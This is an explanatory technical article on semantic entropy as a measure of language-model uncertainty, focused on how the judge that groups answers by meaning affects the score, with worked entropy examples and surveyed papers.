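# How semantic entropy depends on the judge that decides which answers mean the same

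## How semantic entropy is computed and where the judge comes in

Semantic entropy estimates how uncertain a large language model is about its answer to a question. To compute it, a researcher asks the model the same question several times, groups the answers that mean the same, and measures how widely the answers spread over the groups. Semantic entropy is close to zero when nearly all the answers fall into one group and high when every answer means something different. *Semantic Uncertainty* (Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar, 2023) introduced the measure, and *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues, 2024) revised it and tested it on more models and subjects. Grouping the answers requires a judge to decide whether two answers mean the same. The judge can be a classifier, a second language model, a similarity threshold or a person.

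### Why entropy over strings misleads

A language model produces text one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of one. At each step it assigns a probability to every token that could come next, and the product of these probabilities along a string is the probability of the whole string. Entropy summarises how probability spreads over the possible outputs. For a prompt $x$ and outputs $y$ it is

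$$H(Y\mid x) = -\sum_{y} P(y\mid x)\,\ln P(y\mid x).$$

Entropy computed with natural logarithms is measured in nats. A single certain output gives 0 nats, and ten equally likely outputs give ln 10, or about 2.30 nats.

This works well for a system that sorts images, because an image in class 17 is not also in class 29. Two different sentences, however, can mean the same thing. A model may split its probability between "France's capital is Paris" and "Paris is France's capital", and Kuhn and colleagues point out that such a model is not uncertain in any sense that matters to the person asking. Yet this raises the entropy over strings as much as the same split between Paris and Rome would. OATML's *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, a blog post from the Oxford group behind both papers, distinguishes between having many ways to phrase one answer and having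 many different answers.

Discarding the wording seems to lose little useful information. Liang, Ceccatelli and colleagues (2026) found only a weak correlation between how much phrasing varies within a single meaning and whether the answer was correct. Their paper, *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?*, is a survey of uncertainty methods with some experiments on models of seven to eight billion parameters.

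### Sampling, grouping and the entropy of the groups

The computation has three steps. First, the model generates $M$ answers to the same prompt, with only the random seed changing. Farquhar and colleagues sampled ten answers at temperature 1. Temperature sharpens or flattens the token probabilities before sampling, and a value of 1 leaves them unchanged. The researchers also sampled one answer at temperature 0.1 to represent the model's best attempt, and marked that answer right or wrong. The sampling settings matter even before a judge is involved. Kuhn and colleagues got their best results at temperature 0.5, because higher temperatures made the answers more varied but less accurate.

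The second step is to group the answers by meaning, and both papers use entailment to do this. One statement entails another if the second must be true whenever the first is. "Rex is a poodle" entails "Rex is a dog", but not the reverse. The method counts two statements as having the same meaning when they entail each other. The test has to include the question as well as the answers, because "Paris" alone is not a statement and entails nothing. As a reply to "What is the capital of France?", it entails "The capital of France is Paris".

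The test is based on the mathematical idea of an equivalence relation, which is reflexive (each answer means the same as itself), symmetric (if A means the same as B, then B means the same as A) and transitive (if A matches B and B matches C, then A matches C). Any such relation partitions a set of answers, which means it sorts them into classes that do not overlap and that together cover the whole set. Kuhn and colleagues first write the relation as a placeholder that holds between any two sentences with the same meaning, then define it as entailment in both directions. They add in a footnote that theories of meaning are contested, but that much of the dispute can be set aside for a specific model and use.

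The algorithm goes through the answers in order, and the first answer starts a class. The algorithm compares each later answer with one member of each existing class and adds it to a class if the two answers entail each other. An answer that matches no class starts a new one. Checking one member per class is enough only if the judge's verdicts are transitive, and Kuhn and colleagues concede that a real classifier does not guarantee this.

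The third step turns the partition into a number. The probability of a meaning class $c$ is the sum of the probabilities of all the strings $s$ in it, and each of those is in turn a product over tokens:

$$P(c\mid x) = \sum_{s\in c} P(s\mid x) = \sum_{s\in c}\prod_i P(s_i\mid s_{<i},x).$$

Semantic entropy is the entropy of these class probabilities:

$$SE(x) = -\sum_{c} P(c\mid x)\,\ln P(c\mid x).$$

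Nobody can list every string a model might produce, so the sum runs over the classes found in the sample. Length alone lowers a string's probability, so Farquhar and colleagues average the log-probability per token instead of adding it up, though they admit this correction has little theoretical justification. The class totals can then exceed one, so they rescale them to sum to one. The 2023 paper instead used a plain average of the classes' log-probabilities. According to OATML, weighting each term by its probability gave much better results. Scores from the two papers are therefore not directly comparable, even with the same judge.

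Kuhn and colleagues illustrate the effect of grouping with the question about the capital of France. Suppose the model gives "Paris" a probability of 0.5, "It's Paris" 0.4 and "London" 0.1. As three separate strings, these have an entropy of

$$-(0.5\ln 0.5 + 0.4\ln 0.4 + 0.1\ln 0.1) = 0.347 + 0.367 + 0.230 \approx 0.94 \text{ nats}.$$

Once the judge joins "Paris" and "It's Paris", there are two classes, with probabilities 0.9 and 0.1:

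$$-(0.9\ln 0.9 + 0.1\ln 0.1) = 0.095 + 0.230 \approx 0.33 \text{ nats}.$$

The missing 0.62 nats came from wording alone. Kuhn and colleagues compare this with a case in which the three answers are "Paris", "Rome" and "London", again with probabilities 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1. No two of these answers mean the same thing, so the semantic entropy stays at 0.94. Since the probabilities are identical, the scores of 0.33 and 0.94 differ only because of the judge's verdict on whether the second answer means the same as the first.

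Some providers do not release token probabilities, as was true of GPT-4 when Farquhar and colleagues ran their experiments. For such models they proposed discrete semantic entropy, which replaces each class's probability with its share of the sampled answers. If $n_c$ of the $M$ answers fall in class $c$, then

$$SE_{\text{discrete}}(x) = -\sum_{c} \frac{n_c}{M}\,\ln\frac{n_c}{M}.$$

Ten samples of five "Paris", four "It's Paris" and one "London" would give 0.33 again. Farquhar and colleagues found that the discrete version performs about as well as the full one. The discrete version also depends more on the judge, because its formula uses only the sizes of the groups.

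### What the score is meant to detect

Semantic entropy is meant to detect what Farquhar and colleagues call confabulations, which are answers that are both wrong and arbitrary, in that they change with irrelevant details such as the random seed. In their example, a model asked about the target of the cancer drug sotorasib sometimes correctly answers KRAS G12C and sometimes incorrectly answers KRAS G12D, even though the instructions are the same. When answers vary like this between runs, they fall into several meaning classes, which raises the semantic entropy score.

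Semantic entropy does not reveal an error that the model repeats every time. A model may have learned a common misconception from its training data, or it may reason wrongly in the same way on each run, and then all the samples fall into one class. Pishehvar, Morandi and Viswanathan (2026), in *Evaluating Escalation Signals for LLM Routing*, note that a consistently wrong model has a semantic entropy of zero. Liang and colleagues give an example in which a small model's sampled answers to a mathematics question agree on a wrong result, so the score is low. A better judge would not help, because it would be right to group these answers together.

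Researchers usually test the measure by its AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), the probability that a randomly chosen wrong answer has a higher uncertainty score than a randomly chosen right one. An AUROC of 1 is perfect, and 0.5 is no better than chance. Across 30 combinations of task and model, Farquhar and colleagues report an average AUROC of 0.790 for semantic entropy, 0.691 for entropy over strings, 0.698 for asking the model for the probability that its answer is true, and 0.687 for a classifier trained on the model's internal states. These tests count every wrong answer, including the consistent errors that semantic entropy cannot detect, so Farquhar and colleagues treat the figures as a lower bound on how well it finds confabulations.

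### The second decision-maker

The model under test supplies the strings and their probabilities, but not which strings belong together. Liang and colleagues formalize this by distinguishing four places where a researcher can measure uncertainty in a language model: the contributions of its individual components, its hidden state (the vector of numbers it carries from layer to layer), its token probabilities, and the distribution over meanings. The first three can be specified from the model alone. The fourth also needs a relation $R$ between outputs, which is the only part of the scheme that comes from outside the model. They conclude that a measurement of uncertainty over meanings is "only as faithful as the implementation of R".

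In an early study, Kuhn and colleagues counted the distinct meanings among ten answers per question on TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions. The average was 1.89 for questions the model got right and 3.89 for those it got wrong. Used alone as an uncertainty score, this count reached an AUROC of 0.79, against 0.83 for semantic entropy. On CoQA, where the model answers from a supporting passage, the count did less well, with 0.66 against 0.77. The count doesn't use the model's probabilities, so on the trivia questions most of the power to tell right answers from wrong ones came from the judge's grouping.

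In 2023, Kuhn and colleagues used a natural language inference (NLI) model as the judge. An NLI model reads two texts and labels the relation between them as entailment, contradiction or neutral. Theirs was DeBERTa-large, trained on MNLI, a standard collection of labelled sentence pairs. To compare two answers, they gave the model the question with each answer, in both orders, and grouped the answers together only if it returned "entailment" both times. The judge had 1.5 billion parameters, while the largest model whose answers it sorted had 30 billion. A check by hand found the judge right in more than nine cases out of ten.

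Farquhar and colleagues considered DeBERTa again in 2024 but settled on GPT-3.5, a general-purpose language model. Their prompt gives it the question and two possible answers, asks whether the first semantically entails the second, and tells it to respond with one of the same three labels. They say they chose it because its verdicts agreed well with those of human raters and led to good detection of confabulations. In their main experiments, it judged answers from LLaMA 2, Falcon and Mistral models, all built by other developers.

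DeBERTa was still in use in 2026. That autumn, Pishehvar and colleagues used the MNLI version to help decide when a small model should pass a question to a larger one, grouping two answers together when the probability of entailment exceeded 0.5 in both directions. Vashurin, Seleznyov and colleagues (2026), in *Specification-Aware Predictive Uncertainty Decomposition*, used DeBERTa to detect questions that leave out necessary information. *Schema-Guided LLM Verification and Conflict Resolution between LLM-Based and Data-Driven Causal Discovery* (2026) applies it to explanations of cause and effect.

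Some papers decide which answers mean the same in other ways. *Anchor and Check* (2026) groups short answers mainly by exact match after normalising the text, so paraphrases count as different, and uses a small NLI model only as a robustness check. In *Embedding Semantic Entropy*, Raveendran, Baskarakurukkal and colleagues (2026) object that the NLI classifier is an external component that gives little insight into why it groups answers as it does. They instead cluster sentence embeddings, which are vectors that place texts of similar meaning close together. But the encoder that produces those vectors is also a separate model, so the grouping still depends on an external component. They also tune how compact a cluster must be for each combination of model and dataset, picking the value that best predicts errors.

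Raveendran and colleagues observe that a judge makes the uncertainty look too low when it merges distinct meanings and too high when it splits paraphrases. It is harder to tell how far the score moves when the answers stay fixed and only the judge changes. Anyone who wants to compare scores across papers, or to set a threshold above which a system should decline to answer, needs to know this.

For one of their experiments, Vashurin and colleagues pooled the answers of four language models, used DeBERTa to group the pool once, and applied that grouping to all four. Each model kept its own probabilities, but DeBERTa alone determined which answers counted as the same. One may read the resulting score as describing the model that produced the answers, or as partly describing DeBERTa. The score may also depend on the question, since the person who asks it decides which differences between answers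 matter.

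## How entropy changes when groups are split or merged

If the sampled answers stay fixed and only the judge changes, semantic entropy can never fall when the judge splits a group and never rise when it merges two. The rule follows from a property that Shannon (1948) required of any measure of uncertainty in *A Mathematical Theory of Communication*, the founding paper of information theory. When a choice happens in two stages, its entropy should equal the entropy of the first stage plus the average entropy of the second. Shannon's example has three outcomes with probabilities 1/2, 1/3 and 1/6. One can produce the same outcomes by flipping a fair coin and, half the time, choosing again with odds of two to one:

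$$H\left(\tfrac12,\tfrac13,\tfrac16\right) = H\left(\tfrac12,\tfrac12\right) + \tfrac12\,H\left(\tfrac23,\tfrac13\right).$$

In nats, this is 1.011 = 0.693 + 0.318.

### The chain rule for groups of answers

Suppose one judge produces a coarse partition $C$ of the answers and another produces a finer partition $F$, which only splits the groups of $C$. Each fine group $f$ then lies inside a single coarse group $c$, and its probability is $P(f) = P(c)\,P(f\mid c)$, where the second factor is the share of $c$ that $f$ takes up. Taking negative logarithms turns the product into a sum:

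$$-\ln P(f) = -\ln P(c) - \ln P(f\mid c).$$

Averaging both sides over the fine groups, each weighted by its probability, gives the chain rule:

$$H(F) = H(C) + \sum_{c} P(c)\,H(F\mid c).$$

The sum on the right is the average entropy within the coarse groups. Entropy is never negative, so $H(F)\ge H(C)$. The two are equal only if each coarse group with positive probability has all its probability in one fine group. *ATLAS* (2025), a paper on machine learning for networks, uses the same argument to show that dividing a network into smaller communities raises the entropy of the division.

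In *A Characterization of Entropy in Terms of Information Loss*, Baez, Fritz and Leinster (2011) treat merging as a function that sends each fine label to a coarse one. They call the resulting drop in entropy the information loss, which equals the sum in the chain rule. They prove that, apart from the choice of unit, this is the only measure of loss that varies continuously, adds up over successive merges and averages over alternative merges weighted by their probabilities.

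The rule also fixes the range of possible scores. A judge that puts every answer in one group gives zero. A judge that accepts only identical strings gives the entropy of the raw strings, which for ten different strings is 2.30 nats. Every other judge that keeps identical strings together gives a score between these two. Pishehvar and colleagues unintentionally got a score near the maximum when they asked a model for the capital of Australia, even though the model almost always named Canberra. Several samples added different invented details to that answer, so the entailment test put them in separate groups.

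These results hold for any score that is an entropy, including the length-normalised version of Farquhar and colleagues, because each string keeps the same weight whichever group it joins. They do not hold for the 2023 formula of Kuhn and colleagues, which takes a plain average of the groups' negative log-probabilities. With that formula, a more lenient judge can make the model look less certain. Suppose three groups have probabilities 0.49, 0.49 and 0.02, and a judge merges the two large ones. The entropy falls from 0.78 to 0.10, as it should, but the plain average rises from 1.78 to 1.97, because the rare group now makes up half of the average instead of a third.

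### Ten answers about a launch date

An invented example shows how much room the judge has. Asked when a spacecraft launched, a model answers "1 October 1998" four times, "1998" three times, "October 1998" twice and "1999" once. Discrete semantic entropy depends on how closely two dates have to match:

| What has to match | Group sizes | Entropy (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| Exact wording | 4, 3, 2, 1 | 1.28 |
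| Year | 9, 1 | 0.33 |
| Decade | 10 | 0 |

The chain rule accounts for the gap between the first two rows. Within the group of nine answers that give 1998, the shares are 4/9, 3/9 and 2/9, with an entropy of 1.061. The single "1999" has nothing to split. So the entropy by exact wording should be

$$0.325 + 0.9\times 1.061 = 1.280,$$

which it is. Moving from wording to year therefore loses 0.955 nats, and moving from year to decade loses the remaining 0.325. The losses add up to the full 1.280, an instance of the rule in Leinster's *Entropy and Diversity* (2020) that the information lost by two processes in series is the sum of what each loses. None of the three scores contains a mistake in arithmetic. They differ over how much of a date has to match before two answers count as the same.

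For many pairs of judges, neither partition is finer than the other, so the refinement rule cannot be used to predict which entropy will be higher. One judge might join "1 October 1998" to "October 1998" because they agree on the month, and keep "1998" separate. Another might join "October 1998" to "1998" because neither gives a day. The first judge gets groups of six, three and one, with an entropy of 0.90. The second gets groups of four, five and one, with an entropy of 0.94. Both values are below 1.28, the entropy when only identical strings are grouped, because both judges merge some of those groups. The same problem arises when a judge that makes both false splits and false merges is compared with a perfect judge. False splits raise the entropy and false merges lower it, so the score may be too high, too low or right by coincidence.

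### One misplaced answer

How much a single error changes the entropy depends on how the other answers are grouped. The table gives the entropy for each way of dividing ten answers between two groups.

| Split | Entropy | Change from the row above |
|---|---|---|
| 10–0 | 0 | |
| 9–1 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| 8–2 | 0.50 | 0.18 |
| 7–3 | 0.61 | 0.11 |
| 6–4 | 0.67 | 0.06 |
| 5–5 | 0.69 | 0.02 |

If one of ten answers differs from the other nine, semantic entropy rises from zero to almost half its value for an even split between two groups. When the answers are already split evenly, moving one to the other group barely changes the entropy. This is because the function $-p\ln p$ is infinitely steep at $p=0$, so the first small share that a new group receives raises the entropy most.

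Wrongly putting an answer in a new group distorts the entropy more than putting it in the wrong existing group. If the judge moves one answer from an even split into its own group, 5–5 becomes 5–4–1 and the entropy rises from 0.69 to 0.94. By the chain rule, separating one answer from a group of $g$ among $M$ samples adds $g/M$ times the entropy of a split into $1/g$ and $(g-1)/g$. This increase is largest when all the answers belong together.

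False merges distort the score most in the opposite case, when a model's answers are evenly divided. Suppose the model in the sotorasib example named KRAS G12C five times and KRAS G12D five times. If the judge missed the one-letter difference and grouped all ten answers together, the score would fall from 0.69 to zero, and the model would appear certain when it was confabulating.

Yu and Liu (2026), in *Rarity Determines Minimax Rates of Semantic Entropy From Weak Pairwise Judgments*, find a related pattern for a judge that is only slightly better than guessing. The judge compares every pair of answers and calls a pair equivalent with probability $q$ when the meanings differ and with slightly higher probability $q+\Delta$ when they match. Someone who knows $q$ and $\Delta$ can still estimate the entropy from all the verdicts together, without sorting the answers into groups. For $n$ answers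 and at most $K$ meanings, the precision depends on $N = n^K\Delta^{2K-2}$. The best guaranteed squared error shrinks like $1/N$ if none of the meanings is rare, but only like $N^{-1/s}$ if $s$ of them can be rare, with $s$ at least two. Leaving constants aside, the error at $N = 10{,}000$ is one ten-thousandth with no rare meanings and one hundredth with two. The worst case is one dominant meaning with all the others rare, which is close to unanimity.

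This changes if the judge recognises some meanings better than others, which may happen when one meaning tends to come in short answers and another in long ones. In *Meaning-Dependent Judge Sensitivity Changes the Minimax Rate of Semantic Entropy* (2026), Yu and Liu show that the hardest cases then move away from unanimity, to where each meaning's probability is inversely proportional to the judge's sensitivity to it. For three meanings with sensitivities in the ratio 1 : 2 : 4, these probabilities are 4/7, 2/7 and 1/7. With a uniform judge, $\Delta$ can shrink almost as fast as $n^{-3/4}$ while the estimate still converges on the true entropy. With an uneven judge, that limit drops to $n^{-5/8}$, even if this judge recognises every meaning at least as well as the uniform one and the researcher knows its sensitivities exactly. Both papers deal with large samples and very weak judges, so they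 give no error bars for ten answers sorted by a good classifier. But they suggest that average accuracy alone doesn't show how well a judge supports an entropy estimate.

### What AUROC hides

AUROC depends only on whether the wrong or the right answer scores higher in each pair, so it doesn't change when the scores change but keep the same order. *Prefix-Safe Bayesian Belief Tracking for LLM Reasoning Reliability* (2026) proves this pair by pair, and *Calibration-Constrained Diagnostics for Evaluating LLM Self-Evaluation* (2026) calls AUROC "blind to the absolute meaning of confidence scores". A judge can therefore inflate every score without changing the reported AUROC, as long as the order stays the same.

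Take four invented questions, two of which the model answers correctly. A strict judge expels one more answer from a largest group than a lenient judge does:

| Model's answer | Lenient judge | Entropy | Strict judge | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 10 | 0 | 9, 1 | 0.33 |
| Right | 9, 1 | 0.33 | 8, 1, 1 | 0.64 |
| Wrong | 8, 2 | 0.50 | 7, 2, 1 | 0.80 |
| Wrong | 5, 5 | 0.69 | 5, 4, 1 | 0.94 |

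Both judges rank the questions identically and get a perfect AUROC of 1. But if a system declines to answer whenever the entropy exceeds 0.4, with the lenient judge it declines only the two questions it would have got wrong, and with the strict judge it also declines one it would have got right. A score of 0.33 indicates one dissenting answer in ten with the lenient judge, but complete agreement with the strict judge.

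The same problem arises when a researcher converts entropy into a probability of error. The conversion relies on a curve fitted to past results, and a curve fitted with one judge will be wrong for a judge that inflates the scores. A measure such as the Brier score, the average squared gap between a stated probability and the outcome, would reveal this. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Function-Calling* (2026) points out that recalibrating a score with a strictly increasing curve changes where to set the threshold but not which of two scores ranks answers better. AUROC is therefore a reasonable way to choose between judges for ranking questions, but a researcher still has to set the threshold on data grouped by the chosen judge before deploying it.

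Real judges inflate entropy more for some questions than for others, because they split more where the answers are long or varied in wording. This can change how the questions rank. AUROC changes only if a right answer and a wrong one swap places or become tied. Ties are common with discrete semantic entropy, since ten answers can form at most 42 different sets of group sizes. A coarse judge creates more ties by giving many questions zero entropy. For example, grouping by decade gives the same score to a model that always answers 1998 and to one whose answers vary between 1991 and 1999.

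*Anchor and Check* reports a small test on two sets of trivia questions, in which switching from exact match to grouping by entailment lowered the AUROC of every method based on agreement between answers, including semantic entropy, by 1.1 to 2.6 points. In an audit of 200 merged pairs, 8% were clearly wrong. If the new judge kept identical strings together, no question's entropy can have risen, and the entropy of any question with newly merged answers must have fallen, though the change in AUROC doesn't show by how much.

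### Sampling error is a separate problem

Semantic entropy would be uncertain even with a perfect judge, because ten answers may miss some of the meanings a model could produce. McCabe, Melamed and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Semantic Alphabet Size for LLM Uncertainty Quantification*, measured this effect on five models with 3.8 to 12 billion parameters, using semantic entropy computed from 100 samples as a stand-in for the true value. They found that the discrete version with ten samples was too low on average, as was the full version, which uses token probabilities. If the second most common meaning is half as likely as the first, the third is a third as likely as the first, and so on, ten samples should miss at least one meaning when there are more than four.

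This finding conflicts with Kuhn and colleagues' description of their 2023 formula as an unbiased estimator. The formula would be unbiased if every sampled answer contributed the exact probability of its class. But it counts each class once, however often it comes up, and calculates the class's probability from only the strings that appear in the sample.

To correct for unseen meanings, McCabe and colleagues borrow a method that ecologists use to estimate how many species a survey has missed. It relies on singletons, the groups that contain just one answer. If many meanings have turned up only once, there are probably others that have not turned up at all. With $k$ groups among $n$ answers, $f_1$ of them singletons, the Good–Turing estimate of coverage is

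$$\hat C = 1-\frac{f_1}{n}.$$

Coverage here is the estimated chance that the next answer would fall into a group already seen. Dividing $k$ by it gives an estimate of the total number of meanings, $kn/(n-f_1)$. The Chao–Shen estimator uses the same coverage to correct the entropy. It multiplies each group's share $\hat p_i$ by $\hat C$ to leave room for unseen groups, then divides each term by the chance that a group of that size would show up in $n$ samples at all:

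$$\hat H_{CS} = -\sum_{i=1}^{k}\frac{\hat C\hat p_i\,\ln(\hat C\hat p_i)}{1-(1-\hat C\hat p_i)^n}.$$

The Good–Turing estimate fails when every answer is in its own group. McCabe and colleagues therefore combine it with a second estimate of the number of meanings, computed from an NLI model's entailment probabilities for all pairs of answers. Their hybrid uses the larger of the two estimates, or the second alone when every group has one answer. It came closest to the 100-sample value in all 20 combinations of model and dataset. For Mistral on biomedical questions, the mean squared error was 2.04 without correction, 1.31 with Chao–Shen and 0.73 with the hybrid.

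The trouble is that a false split often creates a singleton. The correction has no way to distinguish an answer that really is rare from a paraphrase that the judge failed to recognise, and it takes both as evidence of further meanings not yet seen. Consider ten paraphrases of a single meaning, where the true entropy is zero:

| Judge's groups | Good–Turing estimate of meanings | Uncorrected entropy | Chao–Shen entropy |
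|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 9, 1 | 2.2 | 0.33 | 0.53 |
| 7, 3 | 2 | 0.61 | 0.62 |
| 7, 1, 1, 1 | 5.7 | 0.94 | 1.43 |

The correction has almost no effect if the three stray answers form one group, but if each is its own group, it adds half a nat to a score that was already much too high.

*Improving Semantic Uncertainty Quantification in Language Model Question-Answering* (2026), a paper on adjusting token probabilities with a temperature, audited the groups formed by a DeBERTa judge and found 94% of them correct. Most of the errors were false splits, typically between wordy refusals that all meant "I don't know". If a model declined to answer in ten different ways, the correction could therefore count several of those refusals as singletons.

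The hybrid's good results do not rule out errors from false splits, because the 100-sample benchmark uses the same judge. An estimate can come closer to the benchmark while both contain the same false splits. McCabe and colleagues picked their NLI model after a comparison with human labels. They acknowledge that they take the groups as given and that frequent false splits could bias the final score upwards. They also report three questions on which the hybrid's estimate was about ten times too high. In each case, a model had nearly always given the same answer, but a very rare second meaning appeared by chance among the first ten samples. A false split in a nearly unanimous set would affect the estimate in the same way.

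Two estimates of the number of meanings, the hybrid count and the count from entailment probabilities, detected wrong answers better than ordinary semantic entropy and ranked among the best of the eleven methods tested. The ranking was based on AUROC, so it does not show that the counts themselves were accurate.

Other estimators depend less directly on singletons. McCabe and Huang (2026), in *SENECA*, look for a value of the missing probability that is consistent with the observed group sizes and an estimate of how many groups exist. In simulations with ten samples, their method had the lowest average error whenever there were more groups than samples. *Hallucination Detection on a Budget* (2025) takes a Bayesian approach that updates a probability distribution over the number of meanings and reports a variance with the entropy estimate. Both methods start from the judge's labels, so this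 variance reflects the small sample but not the chance that the labels are wrong.

Drawing more samples reduces sampling error but not the judge's errors. Suppose a judge misses one paraphrase in ten and puts each missed paraphrase in its own group. If ten answers all mean the same, one is put in its own group and the entropy is 0.33. With a hundred such answers, ten are put in their own groups and the entropy rises to 0.56.

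## Mutual entailment as a test for sameness of meaning

Researchers need a definition of sameness of meaning that does not depend on the judge before they can call a verdict a false split or a false merge. For semantic entropy, that definition is mutual entailment. Kuhn and colleagues wrote that two sequences mean the same thing "if and only if" they entail each other. A year later, Farquhar and colleagues weakened this to "only if" and acknowledged that mutual entailment does not always guarantee the same meaning, but their algorithm still treats it as sufficient.

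Both papers trace the idea to a 1968 article by the linguist Peter Culicover on paraphrase and text retrieval, and researchers later used entailment to score machine translations. The test needs no labelled examples from the task at hand. A classifier trained once on general sentence pairs can compare answers about history, medicine or music, and nobody has to list the possible answers in advance. Methods that train a model to predict its own mistakes do need labelled examples, and Kuhn and colleagues note that these methods seem unreliable on unfamiliar kinds of question.

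### From entailment to an equivalence relation

Entailment is reflexive, because every statement follows from itself. It is also transitive: if A entails B and B entails C, then A entails C. It is not symmetric, however. Write $A \Rightarrow B$ for "A entails B" and keep only the pairs for which entailment runs both ways:

$$A \sim B \quad\text{when}\quad A \Rightarrow B \ \text{ and }\ B \Rightarrow A.$$

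Mutual entailment, written $A \sim B$, is reflexive because entailment is, and symmetric because swapping A and B leaves the condition unchanged. It is also transitive, because if $A \sim B$ and $B \sim C$, then A entails C through B, and C entails A through B. The same argument works for any reflexive and transitive relation. For example, "at least as tall as" is such a relation, and when it holds in both directions, two people are the same height.

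We can also think of each statement as the set of possible situations in which it is true. A entails B when B is true in every situation where A is true. If A and B entail each other, their sets are identical, so each meaning class corresponds to one set of situations.

### Why the judge needs the question

A short answer such as "Paris" entails nothing on its own, so the test compares what two answers mean as replies to a particular question. The same two answers can therefore match under one question and differ under another. "No" and "Never" mean the same thing as replies to "Has she ever been to Rome?", but not as replies to "Does she go to Rome every year?", because "No" leaves open that she goes in some years.

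A short answer with its question attached is still not a statement. In the experiments of Kuhn and colleagues, DeBERTa read text such as "What is the capital of France? Paris", but its training data, MNLI, contains mostly complete written sentences. NLI classifiers gave an average similarity of only 0.27 to 1,000 pairs that each matched a model's correct sentence with the bare reference answer, such as "The capital of France is Paris" with "Paris". In *Semantic Uncertainty Quantification Needs Factual Equivalence*, Hoche, Guimard and Franchi (2026) attribute this low score to the mismatch between short answers and the full sentences used in training.

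The same researchers trained their own encoder to recognise answers that give the same fact, once with the question in its input and once without. Leaving the question out lowered the average AUROC from 0.759 to 0.742. The drop appeared in all 18 combinations of model and dataset but was small, perhaps because full-sentence answers repeat much of the question.

### Extra detail, hedges and refusals

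Kaur, Samplawski and colleagues (2024), in *Addressing Uncertainty in LLMs to Enhance Reliability in Generative AI*, object to strict two-way entailment using two answers about the capital of France. The first is "Paris", and the second names Paris but adds that the city is romantic and has more than 2,000 years of history. Only the second answer entails the other, so the test treats them as different in meaning. A model that always names Paris can then look very uncertain, as in the Canberra example.

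Hoche and colleagues raise a similar complaint, but some of their evidence points to errors by the classifier instead. They took 1,000 pairs of correct answers of very different lengths and found an average NLI similarity of 0.29. Their example is "It is Paris" and "The capital city of France is indeed Paris". Given the question, these answers entail each other, so a low score for them is a mistake that a better classifier could correct. But even a perfect judge of entailment would judge the pair from Kaur and colleagues to differ in meaning, because the longer answer contains information that the shorter one lacks.

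A hedged answer and its unhedged version fail the test in both directions. "I think it's Paris" does not entail that the capital is Paris, since the speaker may be wrong, and the capital being Paris does not entail that the speaker thinks so. Basmov, Goldberg and Tsarfaty (2023), in *Simple Linguistic Inferences of Large Language Models (LLMs)*, tested models of the time on this kind of inference. They wrote 100 sentence pairs in nine versions each, with words such as "allegedly" or "probably" only in the first sentence. The correct label was always neutral. An early version of GPT-4 got 70% right, and the other models, including GPT-3.5 and a later GPT-4, got between 5% and 38%. Human annotators were right about 98% of the time across all the inferences in the study.

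This mistake can be useful for grouping answers. A judge that overlooks "I think" is more likely to group "I think it's Paris" with "It's Paris", which is probably what the person asking wants. A judge that reasons more carefully about entailment could split the same answers into more groups.

Mutual entailment can put differently worded refusals in separate groups. "I don't know" describes the speaker and "That information is not available" describes the records, so neither entails the other. Identical refusals form a single group with an entropy of zero, even though none of them answers the question. Farquhar and colleagues met this problem when they used GPT-4 to write biographies. They handled it outside the entailment test, by setting the uncertainty to its maximum if more than half of the answers contained "not available", "not provided", "unknown" or "unclear".

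*VISTA* (Liao, Deng and Ren, 2026) lets refusals form groups like any other response. Its method looks for models that respond to certain images in an unusually uniform way. One tested model, Phi-3.5-Vision, refused 64.7% of questions about pictures of Asian people, while most of the others answered nearly all of them. Semantic entropy was zero in the cases *VISTA* flagged as most suspicious, which included some of these refusals. A model that always declines thus gets the lowest possible uncertainty under this convention and the highest under the other. Both conventions suit their purpose, since *VISTA* was looking for fixed patterns of behaviour and the other study for unreliable claims.

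### All wrong sums mean the same

Arithmetic causes a deeper problem, because in classical logic any two wrong answers to the same sum entail each other. Suppose the question is "What is 17 × 3?" and two sampled answers are 52 and 54. "17 × 3 = 52" is not true in any possible situation, so there is no situation in which it is true and "17 × 3 = 54" is false. The first answer therefore entails the second, and the second entails the first for the same reason, so the two count as equivalent. The correct answer, 51, is true in every situation and forms a separate class.

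Logical entailment therefore allows at most two classes of answers to any sum, one right and one wrong, so the entropy cannot exceed ln 2, or 0.69. A model that gives ten different wrong numbers would have an entropy of zero instead of 2.30, even though it is guessing. Word problems have the same defect if the judge takes the numbers in the question as given. Yet Farquhar and colleagues report that semantic entropy detects confabulations in SVAMP, a collection of elementary-school word problems, with GPT-3.5 as the judge. This would be hard to explain if GPT-3.5 had put all the wrong answers in one class.

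Judges must be applying something closer to "gives the same answer to the question", where two replies match if they supply the same missing information. This relation is neither finer nor coarser than mutual entailment. It separates 52 from 54, which mutual entailment treats as equivalent, and it groups "Paris" with "Paris, a romantic city", even though the first does not entail the second. Switching between the two relations could therefore raise or lower the entropy. The word "entailment" in a prompt or a set of labels does not establish which relation a judge is using, since the judge learned the word from how people use it.

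Hoche and colleagues explicitly replace mutual entailment with factual equivalence, meaning that two responses give exactly the same factual answer to the question. They sampled answers from Llama-3.1-8B and had another language model mark each one right or wrong. They then trained an encoder to place pairs of right answers close together and right answers far from wrong ones. When they computed semantic entropy with this encoder instead of the NLI classifier, the average AUROC over the 18 combinations rose from 0.610 to 0.726.

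Part of this gain may reflect a weak baseline. On one dataset, the NLI version scored 0.488, slightly worse than chance, and its average is far below the 0.790 that Farquhar and colleagues obtained with a different judge and different models. The training labels also mark all right answers to a question as equivalent, which is wrong for questions such as "Name a river in France". No training pair consists of two wrong answers, so the encoder is not directly trained to keep 52 apart from 54, though Hoche and colleagues report that it does group identical wrong answers together.

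### Looser rules in practice

McCabe and colleagues call the original rule "strict entailment" because a single "neutral" verdict is enough to treat two answers as different in meaning. Farquhar and colleagues do not explain in their GPT-3.5 prompt what "semantically" adds to "entail", so the standard depends on the judge.

For the biographies, the same researchers used a looser rule, which they called "non-defeating". Two answers match if at least one entails the other and the judge, here DeBERTa, finds no contradiction in either direction. The researchers broke each biography into single claims and had a language model write questions that each claim might answer. GPT-4 answered those questions in as few words as possible, and DeBERTa compared the short answers with the original claim. They loosened the rule because DeBERTa missed slightly more entailments than GPT-3.5 or GPT-4 did. The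 set-up was probably another reason. If the claim is "She was born in Leeds in 1950" and the answer to "Where was she born?" is "Leeds", the claim entails the answer but not the reverse, so a strict rule would separate them no matter how good the judge was.

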